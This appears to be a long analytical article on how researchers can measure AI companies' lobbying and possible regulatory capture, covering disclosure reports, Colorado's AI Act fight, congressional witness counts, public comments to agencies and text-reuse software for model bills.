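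The computer page of Anthropic's lobbying report lists 12 numbered bills, including the Chip Security Act and the GUARD Act, alongside entries as broad as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". It doesn't give the company's position on any of them. The entry for the Chip Security Act reads "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which would be equally accurate whether Anthropic wanted the bill strengthened, weakened or defeated. The report doesn't divide the company's spending between bills, and it identifies the people Anthropic lobbied only as the House, the Senate, the White House and two departments. It also has no field for wording the company asked for.

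The report doesn't mention the Great American AI Act, the federal preemption draft released in June. Anthropic may have lobbied on it under the heading of AI legislation and standards, or may not have lobbied on it at all. Drafts are easy to leave out because they have no bill number, even though much of the bargaining over a bill happens at that stage.

Other companies give less detail. The first issue page of OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". A researcher who counted the bills listed would conclude that Anthropic lobbied on far more legislation than OpenAI, but Anthropic may only have filled in the form more fully.

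Some contacts don't have to appear in lobbying reports. The law counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits these reports for Congress. An AI researcher who briefs two senators but spends the rest of those three months on research would not be listed. GAO also isn't required to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place.

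Journalists can sometimes supply the missing names. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The article is better evidence of access than a quarterly report because it connects particular companies with particular offices. It doesn't show what the aides changed afterwards, and aides who wanted to learn about chips and models would have had good reason to go.

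### Reports in the states and the EU

Other governments require different details, and Colorado's rules come closest to filling the most important gap.

| System | Frequency | Position on a bill | People lobbied | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Quarterly | No | Chamber or agency only | One total for the quarter |
| California | Quarterly | No | Agencies, but not individual legislators | One total for the quarter |
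| New York | Every two months | No, at the time of the 2025 fight over the RAISE Act | Person, agency or legislative body | Fees and expenses for each client |
| Colorado | Monthly | Yes | Not for ordinary meetings | Payments from each client |
| European Union | Yearly | No | Officials and members of parliament publish many meetings separately | A range for the year |

In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill that lists the organisations that sent letters for and against it. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cites a tally from one such analysis of SB 1047, in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. The legislature passed the bill anyway and the governor then vetoed it, so the tally would have helped predict the veto but not the legislature's vote.

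The EU's published meeting records link a named official to a named company on a given date, which the American reports do not. A researcher still needs another source, such as a consultation response, to find out what the company asked for.

### Turning reports into data

To study thousands of reports, researchers have to convert them into a database. The best-known academic database is LobbyView, created by the political scientist In Song Kim at MIT. It links the clients named in federal reports to companies and the issues listed there to bills.

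Linking the bills means searching the issue descriptions for bill numbers, which can be inconsistently formatted or missing. Anthropic's report lists one bill as "S.4707" and another as "S. 4728", with a space, and gives no number for the AI National Security Safeguards Act, so a program has to find that bill by its title. Bill numbers also restart with each new Congress, every two years, so the program has to use the report's date to work out which S.4707 the company meant.

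Entity matching links records of the same client under different names, such as Facebook and Meta. Lobbyists' records also need matching, because the federal register has a separate record for each firm a lobbyist works for. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a public database, combines records that very likely belong to the same person.

Lobbying money is easy to count twice. When a company hires an outside lobbying firm, the firm reports its fee as income, and the company is supposed to include the same fee in its own expenses. In 2025, firms reported $2.8 billion in fees, and organisations lobbying for themselves reported $3.3 billion in expenses. Adding these gives about $6.2 billion, but LegiList counts only the larger figure for each organisation and arrives at $5.3 billion.

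Counting both a report and its amended version causes a similar error. Anthropic first reported spending $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, then amended the figure to $920,000, and LegiList shows both. Anthropic's 2025 total is $3.13 million with only the amended figure, but $4.04 million with both. The company spent about $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, so the mistake would reverse the finding in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that it spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

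Companies also use different definitions of lobbying in their reports. They may use the one in the lobbying law, as Anthropic (2026) did for its first-quarter report, or one of two from tax law. One of the tax definitions includes attempts to influence state legislation and the general public, so two companies that spent the same amount lobbying Congress could report different totals.

### How much lobbying is about AI?

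In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.2 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and Meta $5.99 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

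*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the three companies add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added outside firms' fees to totals that already included them. Comparing Stan's second-quarter total with POGO's third-quarter total would show a 70% increase that neither source reports.

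Meta's total is a bad measure of its AI lobbying because its first-quarter report also covered data privacy, encryption and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying in the same quarter, including $772,000 to outside firms for work on AI-related issues. Microsoft's own staff presumably lobbied on AI too, so it probably spent between the two figures on AI lobbying. Even for Anthropic, whose entire business is AI, the total includes lobbying on defence contracts and energy supply as well as on safety rules.

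Industry-wide totals have the same problem. Oprysko reports that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026. But some of their clients were trying to sell AI tools to the government and had no interest in how Congress regulated AI. One startup, Coretsu, paid lobbyists $610,000, more than Anthropic spent on outside firms.

The $53 million was 36% more than a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. Yet Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes a later, smaller figure, $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, as a record. Both figures come from Bloomberg Government's analyses, so it probably changed its definition of AI-related work or added late reports. Lobbying on AI is clearly growing, but the measured rate of growth depends on which work and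 reports are counted.

The most useful figure for the number of groups is OpenSecrets' count of 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, given in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. More than 100 groups hired lobbyists for the first time in the first quarter of 2026, according to Oprysko. OpenSecrets also counted more than 3,500 reports in 2025, a figure easily confused with the more than 3,500 lobbyists in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter regulation, included people who lobbied on data centers and self-driving cars in its count. It concludes that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but a count of lobbyists can't show that Congress would have acted without them.

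### Predicting lobbying from a bill's text

If lobbying changed bills in consistent ways, a computer might recognise a lobbied bill by its wording. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, tested this on about 103,000 federal bills, a little over half of which appeared in lobbying reports. They trained several programs on most of the bills and tested them on an unseen fifth. One of the simplest programs, which was among the best, scored each word or phrase in a bill higher if the bill used it often and most other bills did not, then learned which scores went with lobbying.

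The best programs classified about 78% of the test bills correctly. Accuracy rose to 88% when the researchers compared only bills lobbied at least 50 times with bills not lobbied at all.

Slobozhan and colleagues assumed that lobbying changes a bill's text. But interest groups choose which bills to lobby on, so the programs may have detected what attracts lobbyists. About 74% of finance bills had been lobbied, compared with 10% of bills commemorating a person or event. Predicting the more common answer for each bill's subject would be right about 63% of the time, and predicting "lobbied" every time would be right about 53% of the time. The wording therefore adds information beyond the subject, but that information could be about how much money is at stake.

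The researchers accept that some lobbying leaves a bill's text unchanged or corrects a minor error. They also suggest using the method to find undisclosed lobbying. For AI bills this would produce many false alarms, because a bill that regulates frontier developers would look like one they had lobbied on even if they hadn't. To find out what lobbying changed, a researcher has to compare a bill's text before and after a request.

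### What lobbyists sell

Companies could be paying lobbyists for what they know about a subject or for whom they know in Congress. "Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?", a 2014 paper by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, uses federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008 to distinguish the two. Suppose a lobbyist who works on health bills is connected to a senator who moves from the health committee to the defence committee. A lobbyist hired for health expertise should keep working on health, while one hired for access to the senator should start working on defence.

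The economists counted a lobbyist as connected to a legislator if the lobbyist had donated to the legislator's campaigns. They found that when legislators moved to new subjects, the lobbyists connected to them tended to follow. They also found a group of specialists with connections to politicians of both parties, which suggests that even legislators who disagreed with these lobbyists valued their knowledge. Clients paid a premium for connections more consistently than for expertise.

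The result is strong evidence against the idea that lobbyists mainly sell technical knowledge, but weaker evidence of capture. A legislator who has just joined a committee needs help quickly and may turn to a lobbyist they already know, who then hires an engineer to explain the subject. That help would be a legislative subsidy, even though it came through a personal connection.

"Revolving Door Lobbyists", a 2012 paper by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, estimated what such connections are worth. It measured how lobbyists' revenue changed when the member of Congress they had once worked for left office. Those who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for those who had worked for more powerful senators. The results for former House staff were weaker.

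A lobbyist still understands tax law after a senator leaves office, so a sudden drop in the lobbyist's revenue at that point must come from losing something else the client was buying. Access to the senator is the obvious candidate, but clients may also have been paying for a former aide's knowledge of which arguments the senator would take seriously, which also loses its value when the senator leaves. In either case, clients were paying for a relationship with one politician, which they would have little reason to do if they were only supplying technical facts that any office could use.

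### Repeating the test on AI lobbyists

Researchers could repeat Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi's test on AI without new disclosure laws. Reports already list lobbyists and, for new ones, their former government jobs. Of three new lobbyists in Anthropic's first-quarter report, one had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until that January, and another had worked for Senator Patty Murray and then as a White House liaison to the Senate. The second-quarter report leaves the fields for former jobs blank, so a researcher has to search earlier reports. A firm that Anthropic hired gave similar details when it registered with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, including a lobbyist's past work for Roger Wicker, now a senator.

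The committee changes in the new Congress in January 2027 would suit this test. Among lobbyists at outside firms who worked on AI in 2026, a researcher could compare those connected to a member who then left a committee that handles AI bills with those whose connected members stayed on their committees.

As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 lobbyists whose members changed committees take up the new committee's subject within a year, while 12 of 100 in the comparison group take up a new subject of the same kind. The difference, 18 percentage points, would be an estimate of the share who follow the member. The researcher should also count how many continue to work on AI, since a lobbyist can take up the new subject without dropping AI.

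The company's own lobbyists would be of little use for this. If a friendly legislator joins the agriculture committee, an Anthropic employee is unlikely to start lobbying on crop insurance. Lobbyists at outside firms can follow a legislator to almost any issue because they have many clients.

AI also makes the subjects harder to separate than they were in 2008. Anthropic lists AI in health care, AI in the workplace and AI procurement by the military. A lobbyist who follows a member from a technology committee to a health committee could stay an AI specialist while appearing to change subjects. A researcher would have to read the issue descriptions and judge whether the new work required the same knowledge. Work on military chips probably requires the same knowledge as work on chip exports, but work on hospital payments probably doesn't.

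### Do better-funded groups win?

Even if companies are buying access, it may not win them much. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists addressed this in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They used federal reports to choose lobbyists at random, weighted towards the most active, and asked each which issue they had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. Through interviews and public documents, they worked out who was on each side and what each side wanted, which the reports omit.

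*Lobbying and Policy Change* found that the side with more money, members and lobbyists was only slightly more likely to get its way. On most of the issues it studied, policy had not changed after four years. One reason the advantage was small is that rich organisations often oppose each other or work alongside poor ones, so the two sides can be closer in resources than a list of the biggest spenders suggests. AI fits this pattern, since Anthropic supported SB 53 while trade associations that represent other technology companies criticised it.

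Resources may still matter despite this finding. Existing policy already reflects earlier political fights, and a rich industry that likes that policy only has to prevent change. Until recently the federal government had few rules for frontier developers, so a company that wanted none could benefit whenever Congress failed to agree. The study also began with issues that someone was lobbying on, so it would probably miss any proposal that an industry's resources had kept from ever being taken seriously.

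### The fight over Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024. By the legislature's special session in August 2025, nearly everyone involved wanted something in it changed. For *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law*, Lima-Strong (2025) interviewed Jesse Paul and Taylor Dolven, two Colorado Sun reporters who had covered the session. Dolven had counted 127 groups that paid lobbyists to influence legislators. Many of the groups came from technology and health care, and the full count included Google, Amazon, Verizon, PayPal, Salesforce and several chambers of commerce.

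Paul said the 127 groups "all had different things that they wanted out of the bill". Smaller technology companies and some investors favoured a bill that would have removed many of the law's rules and relied on existing consumer protection law. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had written the original act, proposed his own bill, which reduced reporting requirements and changed who would be liable when an AI system caused harm. Consumer groups, unions and smaller technology companies agreed on a version of it, but the largest technology companies complained that they had been left out, and the agreement soon collapsed.

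By then technology companies preferred delaying the original law to accepting Rodriguez's changes. The legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 and made no other changes.

Even the best disclosure rules can leave a lobbyist's view of regulation unclear. Colorado requires lobbyists to record a position on a bill, not on regulation in general. A company that thought Rodriguez's bill too strict and a consumer group that thought it too lenient could both have reported opposing it. A researcher who counted both as opponents of AI regulation would be wrong about the consumer group. The company might also have supported the bill on Thursday and opposed it on Sunday because the liability clause had changed.

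The delay suited the industry, but the legislators had their own reasons for it. The reporters described confusion about how AI systems reach decisions and about which state agencies used them. Companies said they could not explain some of those decisions because the systems change as they operate, and legislators were reluctant to believe them. According to Dolven, Rodriguez eventually supported the delay partly because he didn't fully understand how the state used AI. A legislator in that position might sensibly want more time, but might also give in easily to sustained pressure.

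In May 2026, after a federal judge had blocked the act, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, and the industry had sought a less demanding law for two years. The lobbying reports would look much the same whether the companies or the court's ruling had forced the legislature to give way, or legislators had concluded that the first law was unworkable. Because the act affected so many businesses, heavy lobbying was nearly certain in all three cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

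Lobbying reports are more useful for checking narrower claims. Anyone who accuses a company of causing an amendment has to show that it paid someone to work on the bill beforehand, and the reports can establish this. If no report exists, the accusation is weaker, though the company may have worked through a trade association or through employees who don't count as lobbyists.

Lobbying reports are also less informative when the client's name doesn't show who is behind it. One of the most active groups in Denver was the Colorado Independent AI Coalition, which had one of the capitol's most powerful lobbyists. Paul could not find out who was behind the coalition, but he doubted it was the largest companies because their own lobbyists were fighting it. Federal registrations have a field for outside organisations that pay more than $5,000 a quarter towards a client's lobbying and actively participate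 in it. A similar field in Colorado might have shown who was behind the coalition.

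## Who supplies the information lawmakers use

Lobbying reports leave out what companies told legislators. Committee hearings and public consultations provide some of this information, because they record who gave advice and often the advice itself. They can also provide evidence for the innocent explanation, that legislators were seeking expertise.

### Signs of expertise-seeking

Legislators who wanted to learn about AI and judged advice by a bill's public purpose would probably consult several kinds of adviser and find out what each stood to gain. They would check important claims, reject some of the advice and explain why. A researcher can count these actions, but a captured committee could imitate them.

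| Sign | What to count | How a captured committee could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of adviser | Witnesses or meetings, by type of organisation | Invite a professor, a charity and a startup that all depend on one company's money |
| Disclosed interests | Share of advisers who state their employers, funders and shareholdings | Accept disclosures too vague to be useful |
| Checked claims | Share of technical claims that staff traced to an independent source | Check them with a consultant whom the company recommended |
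| Refused advice | Share of each group's requests that the committee turned down | Refuse the trivial requests and grant the one that matters |
| Reasons | Share of decisions on requests that came with a written explanation | Copy the explanation from the company's letter |

Refusals are the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a company makes ten requests, and the committee refuses nine minor ones but grants an exemption for the company's main product. The 90% refusal rate would make the committee look independent. A lobbyist who expected someone to calculate that rate could also raise it by adding a few hopeless requests. Researchers should therefore rank the requests by their value to the company before looking at the committee's answers.

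A committee's refusal of the industry's most valuable request is better evidence against capture. If honest committees refused it 60% of the time and captured ones 20%, the likelihood ratio would be one-third, and a refusal would lower an observer's probability of capture from 30% to 12.5%.

The variety of advisers has a ready-made measure. Ban, Park and You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, calculated it for congressional hearings by taking each type of witness's share of the total:

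*diversity = 1 − the sum of the squared shares*

A score of zero means every witness was the same type. In May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee opened a series of hearings called "Oversight of AI" with three witnesses: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Two company witnesses and one academic give a score of 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)², or 0.44. But Marcus has also founded AI companies, and if he counts as industry, the score falls to zero. Neither score reflects that Marcus is a prominent critic of OpenAI.

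### Who testifies about AI

Ban and colleagues collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up 25% of those whose affiliation they could identify, corporations 9%, universities and think tanks 8%, nonprofits 8% and trade associations 6%. The committee's chair has the final say over most invitations, although members of the minority party can call their own witnesses on at least one day. A witness list therefore shows whom the chair wanted the public to hear. Those witnesses may not be the people who informed the committee.

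*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) has the fullest count for AI, covering the six "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 participants. Eight of them (38%) represented only the technology industry. The count rises to 11 (52%) if it includes three researchers with industry ties, and to 13 (62%) if it also includes two people who had left the industry. One of those two, William Saunders, had quit OpenAI and signed the "Right to Warn" letter about AI companies' incentives, so counting his testimony as industry influence would be odd.

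Even the lowest figure for the corporate share of witnesses, 38%, is about four times the share in Ban and colleagues' data. But seven of the 21 witnesses held university posts, also about four times the usual share. Federal officials, normally the largest group, were absent. Leach coded no witness as a current civil society representative, though one advised the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy.

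The type of hearing explains some of this. Ban and colleagues found that committees invite relatively more researchers and corporations when they are not considering a bill, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups when they are. The AI hearings covered broad topics such as journalism and election deepfakes, so it would be fairer to compare them with other technology hearings that did not consider a bill.

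A lack of staff can also lead to a shortage of independent witnesses. Until 1995 Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which advised committees on new technologies. After Republican leaders closed it, the two House committees that had used it most invited fewer outside researchers relative to other committees, although they might have been expected to invite more. Researchers had averaged 7.3% of witnesses before the closure, and the relative drop was at least 24% of that average. Ban and colleagues suggest that simultaneous cuts to committee staff left fewer people to find and prepare expert witnesses.

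Leach also analysed what the witnesses said, and argues that senators took up three ideas from industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building American values into it. For example, Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not yet do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification.

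Another example fails a hoop test. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally, that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the image from Dally's testimony. The ideas also came from outside industry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

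### Information capture

Advisers can also gain influence by supplying more information than anyone else can handle. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) defines information capture as the use of excessive information, and the effort needed to process it, to gain control over an agency's decisions.

When a US agency proposes a rule, it must consider every comment it receives, and commenters don't have to be brief or clear. As the record grows longer and more technical, groups with little money stop reading it and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from those who can afford to continue.

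Suppose a charity's only analyst has 40 hours to spend on a proposed AI rule and reads 30 pages an hour. The analyst can read all of a 1,000-page record. If companies add another 5,000 pages, the analyst can read only a fifth of the total, while a company with five such analysts can still read everything.

The process Wagner describes doesn't require weak or corrupt officials, and it can happen without anyone intending it. An agency can even do it to outsiders by issuing a rule too complicated for them to follow. Unintended cases would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but they could do the same damage.

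The theory fits legislatures less well. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which well-resourced groups filed massive comments, apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. That motive is weaker for a bill, because courts don't generally ask whether a legislature answered its critics, and a senator's staff can ignore a 300-page letter. For bills, complexity may matter more than volume. Few people outside the leading AI companies could say whether SB 1047's computing threshold for fine-tuned models was sensible, so few could have contradicted a company that offered an answer.

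### Comments on federal AI policy

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in public comments to federal agencies on AI. They searched the government's official record of proposed rules and requests for information, and kept 40 dockets (the files for each proposal or request) that were mainly about AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. From the 13,698 comments in these dockets, they removed those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. That left 2,664 comments, which came from only 26 of the dockets, based on one of the study's main models.

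The study used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find citations, including links, footnotes and reference lists. In a test on 101 comments marked up by hand, the model found about 90% of the sentences that contained citations and just over 80% of the links and references. A little under a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. These errors would distort a comparison between groups only if the model handled some groups' documents worse than others'.

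The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations by type. Just over half were to websites, and the rest were to research articles, government documents and legal sources. Because longer comments contain more citations, they compared commenters with a regression that takes length into account. In simplified form, it is:

*log(expected citations) = business baseline + commenter type + 1.26 × log(length) + organisation + docket*

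The last two terms adjust for organisations that always cite heavily and for dockets that invite more evidence. The baseline is a business comment of typical length, which has about four citations. The table converts the study's ratios into expected citations for comments of that length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
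| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The plausible range for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.3 for universities and 1.8 to 3.0 for civil society, both clearly above 1. Under this model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business comment would have to be twice as long as a university's to cite as much. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

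Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, since businesses did not supply more technical evidence than others. This is useful evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm officials with research. But Wagner was worried about volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes much of the difference in volume between commenters. The table could look the same even if companies' submissions were five times as long as charities'. The study also left out attachments such as appended reports, which might contain much of the material.

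Companies may also supply evidence through their trade associations. These associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses, and Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their experience while their associations make the legal case. Counting only the firms' own comments would therefore understate what the industry supplied. The data also don't include private meetings, phone calls or lobbyists' drafts, which Wagner's theory also covers.

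About half of business comments contained a self-citation, meaning a reference to something the commenter's organisation had produced. The researchers had expected businesses to rely unusually heavily on their own work, but no other group differed reliably from them. Of the 779 commenters examined, 38 (5%) made 55% of the self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

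Of the research articles that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses and 14% for civil society. These figures contradict the claim in the study's discussion section that businesses most often refer to their own research. The university figure should be read with caution, because a professor who cites a stranger in another department of the same university counts as citing their own organisation.

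Preprints, papers that researchers release before peer review, made up 42% of the citations to research articles. No group used them reliably more than another once the model allowed for differences between organisations. But when organisations cited their own research, preprints made up 64% of the citations for businesses, 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. That pattern is based on 117 business citations, and Tran and colleagues present it only as a lead for further work. Legislators who want to check a company's claim may find that the supporting paper comes from the same company and has had no outside review.

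The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between honest brokers, who widen the choices open to policymakers, and issue advocates, who narrow them. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because the groups cited many kinds of sources. Citation counts can't establish this, because a group can cite 30 papers that all support its preferred rule, and the data do not record what each commenter wanted, how good its sources were, or whether any official read them.

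### Do comments change rules?

Nobody can yet test whether the AI comments had any effect, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Research on other subjects is mixed. According to Tran and colleagues' review, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data, including *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), found evidence that they did.

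In a newer study, described by Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments they had rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Levin (2025) explains that agencies must respond to significant comments, and Love argues that they acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Counting references to companies would therefore overestimate the companies' influence, and written reasons may reflect fear of a lawsuit rather than open-mindedness.

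Commenters' success rates also depend on what they ask for. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that on economically important rules, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for substantive changes did so much less often. If one group mostly asks for clarifications and another for new obligations, the first will have a higher success rate even if officials treat both fairly.

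Sending agencies large numbers of comments seems to achieve little. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* compared campaigns' requests with changes to environmental rules on five points, such as which businesses and substances the rule covered. The requests matched the changes on all five points in 19% of cases and on none in 54%. Even the matches may be coincidences, and Balla, Beck and colleagues caution in *Lost in the Flood* that their data on such campaigns can't provide definitive evidence of direct influence.

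Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but it was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party, who had more power over it. One would expect officials seeking expertise to respond to quality, although well-funded groups can also afford to write better comments.

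Researchers sometimes have no public comments to study because an agency skipped the comment period. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) found that six US science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration and skipped the comment period for 182 of them. Legislatures have even fewer obligations, since a lawmaker can accept a company's wording for a bill without publishing the request or the reason. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that agencies state what public participation changed in each rule. A committee that did the same for an AI bill would give researchers three of the signs: who advised it, what it refused and why.

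### Undisclosed ties and funded advisers

Counting advisers by type works only if their interests are known. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published by 17 researchers in 2024, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai.

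In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer that several authors had affiliations besides the universities listed, and that the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that this still did not disclose the conflicts. They have a point, because readers still cannot tell which authors have unlisted affiliations, or with which companies. The authors' defence may still be true, since people with company ties can sincerely want better evidence. The other 12 authors signed the same text, and Casper and colleagues reported no undisclosed company ties for them.

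Casper and colleagues argue for earlier regulation, particularly rules that would produce more evidence about AI's risks. They examined only one article. To know whether the omission was unusual, a researcher would have to check articles on both sides of the debate for undisclosed company positions, shareholdings and foundation grants. If about 30% of authors on each side left something out, the problem would be weak disclosure habits across the field more than concealment by one side.

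Industry ties can also weaken a benchmark. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs, co-led the California working group whose report provides a public-interest benchmark for SB 53. A critic could cite this connection to reject the benchmark, but would have to explain why the group stressed independent evaluation, which many developers would rather avoid.

The same question applies to advisers inside legislative offices. In October 2023, Politico reported on fellows who came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, and that the resulting rules might protect large developers. Horizon says that it doesn't promote particular policies and that fellows work for the offices that host them.

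Both accounts could be accurate. A fellow can follow a senator's instructions and still influence which risks appear in a briefing, and a foundation can shape a debate through the kind of people it funds without instructing any of them. The host office presumably knew who was paying the fellow, whereas the article did not name the affiliations for its readers. But a bill's public record doesn't normally show that a fellow worked on it, so outsiders may know less about the fellow than about a registered lobbyist.

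Offices that want a specialist in AI risk may already care about it, so comparing offices that have fellows with all other offices would mostly measure that existing interest. It would be better to compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with similar offices that asked but got none, perhaps because there were too few fellows that year. If the first group later sponsored more bills on catastrophic risk, and fewer on subjects such as discrimination, the fellows probably changed the offices' priorities. The same design would work for a fellowship funded by AI companies, with sponsorship of bills to override state laws as one of the outcomes.

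## Copied language between model bills and introduced bills

A bill's public record seldom shows who drafted it, but its wording sometimes does. Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups write model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. When a legislator introduces one with few changes, anyone who has both documents can see the overlap. Researchers call this text reuse and have written software that looks for it across thousands of bills.

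### How software compares two texts

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) used one of the simpler methods, which has five steps, in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a joint study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University.

1. Split the template and the bill into sentences.
2. Discard any sentence shorter than ten words, since short ones often match by accident.
3. Score each remaining pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other.
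4. Count a template sentence as copied if its best score reaches 80%.
5. Flag the bill if it contains at least ten copied sentences.

The two sentences below are shortened from definitions in a California bill at different dates in 2024.

- A tool that makes, or is a controlling factor in making, consequential decisions.
- A tool that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions.

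Each has 13 words. Turning the first into the second takes one deletion ("controlling") and one insertion ("substantial"), so the score is:

*1 − edits ÷ total words = 1 − 2 ÷ 26 = 92%*

The software counts characters instead of words, which gives about 90%. The pair is a match by either count, but the two definitions would produce different laws. A program that ranks job applicants for a manager to choose from may be a substantial factor in who gets hired without being the controlling factor. A high score therefore shows that two passages are related, but someone has to read them to tell whether they have the same legal effect.

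Legislators often put a sentence from a model bill inside a longer one of their own, so the software compares the shorter text with each stretch of the longer one and keeps the highest similarity score.

Another common method, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, comes from biology, where researchers use it to compare genetic sequences. It awards points for each word that two documents share in the same order, deducts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the stretch with the highest total. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied it to about 500,000 state bills. A New Jersey bill on tax credits for renewable energy shared a long passage with a North Carolina bill, giving that pair a score of 388, and a shorter passage with a Georgia bill, giving that pair a score of 110. Of roughly 225 million pairs of bills, only about 1.3 million scored above 100.

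Some high scores come from boilerplate, the standard legal phrases that appear in bills on every subject. Linder and colleagues reduced a passage's score if its vocabulary resembled that of 1,000 other matched passages chosen at random:

*adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the other passages)*

In a hypothetical example, a passage that scores 100 drops to 90 if its average similarity is 0.1, but to 20 if its average similarity is 0.8, because it is then probably procedural.

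Linder and colleagues checked their scores against the National Conference of State Legislatures' lists of bills on the same policy. Pairs of bills that scored well above 100 nearly always appeared on the same list, but most pairs from the same list scored lower. A strong match is therefore good evidence that two bills are related, but its absence does little to show that they aren't.

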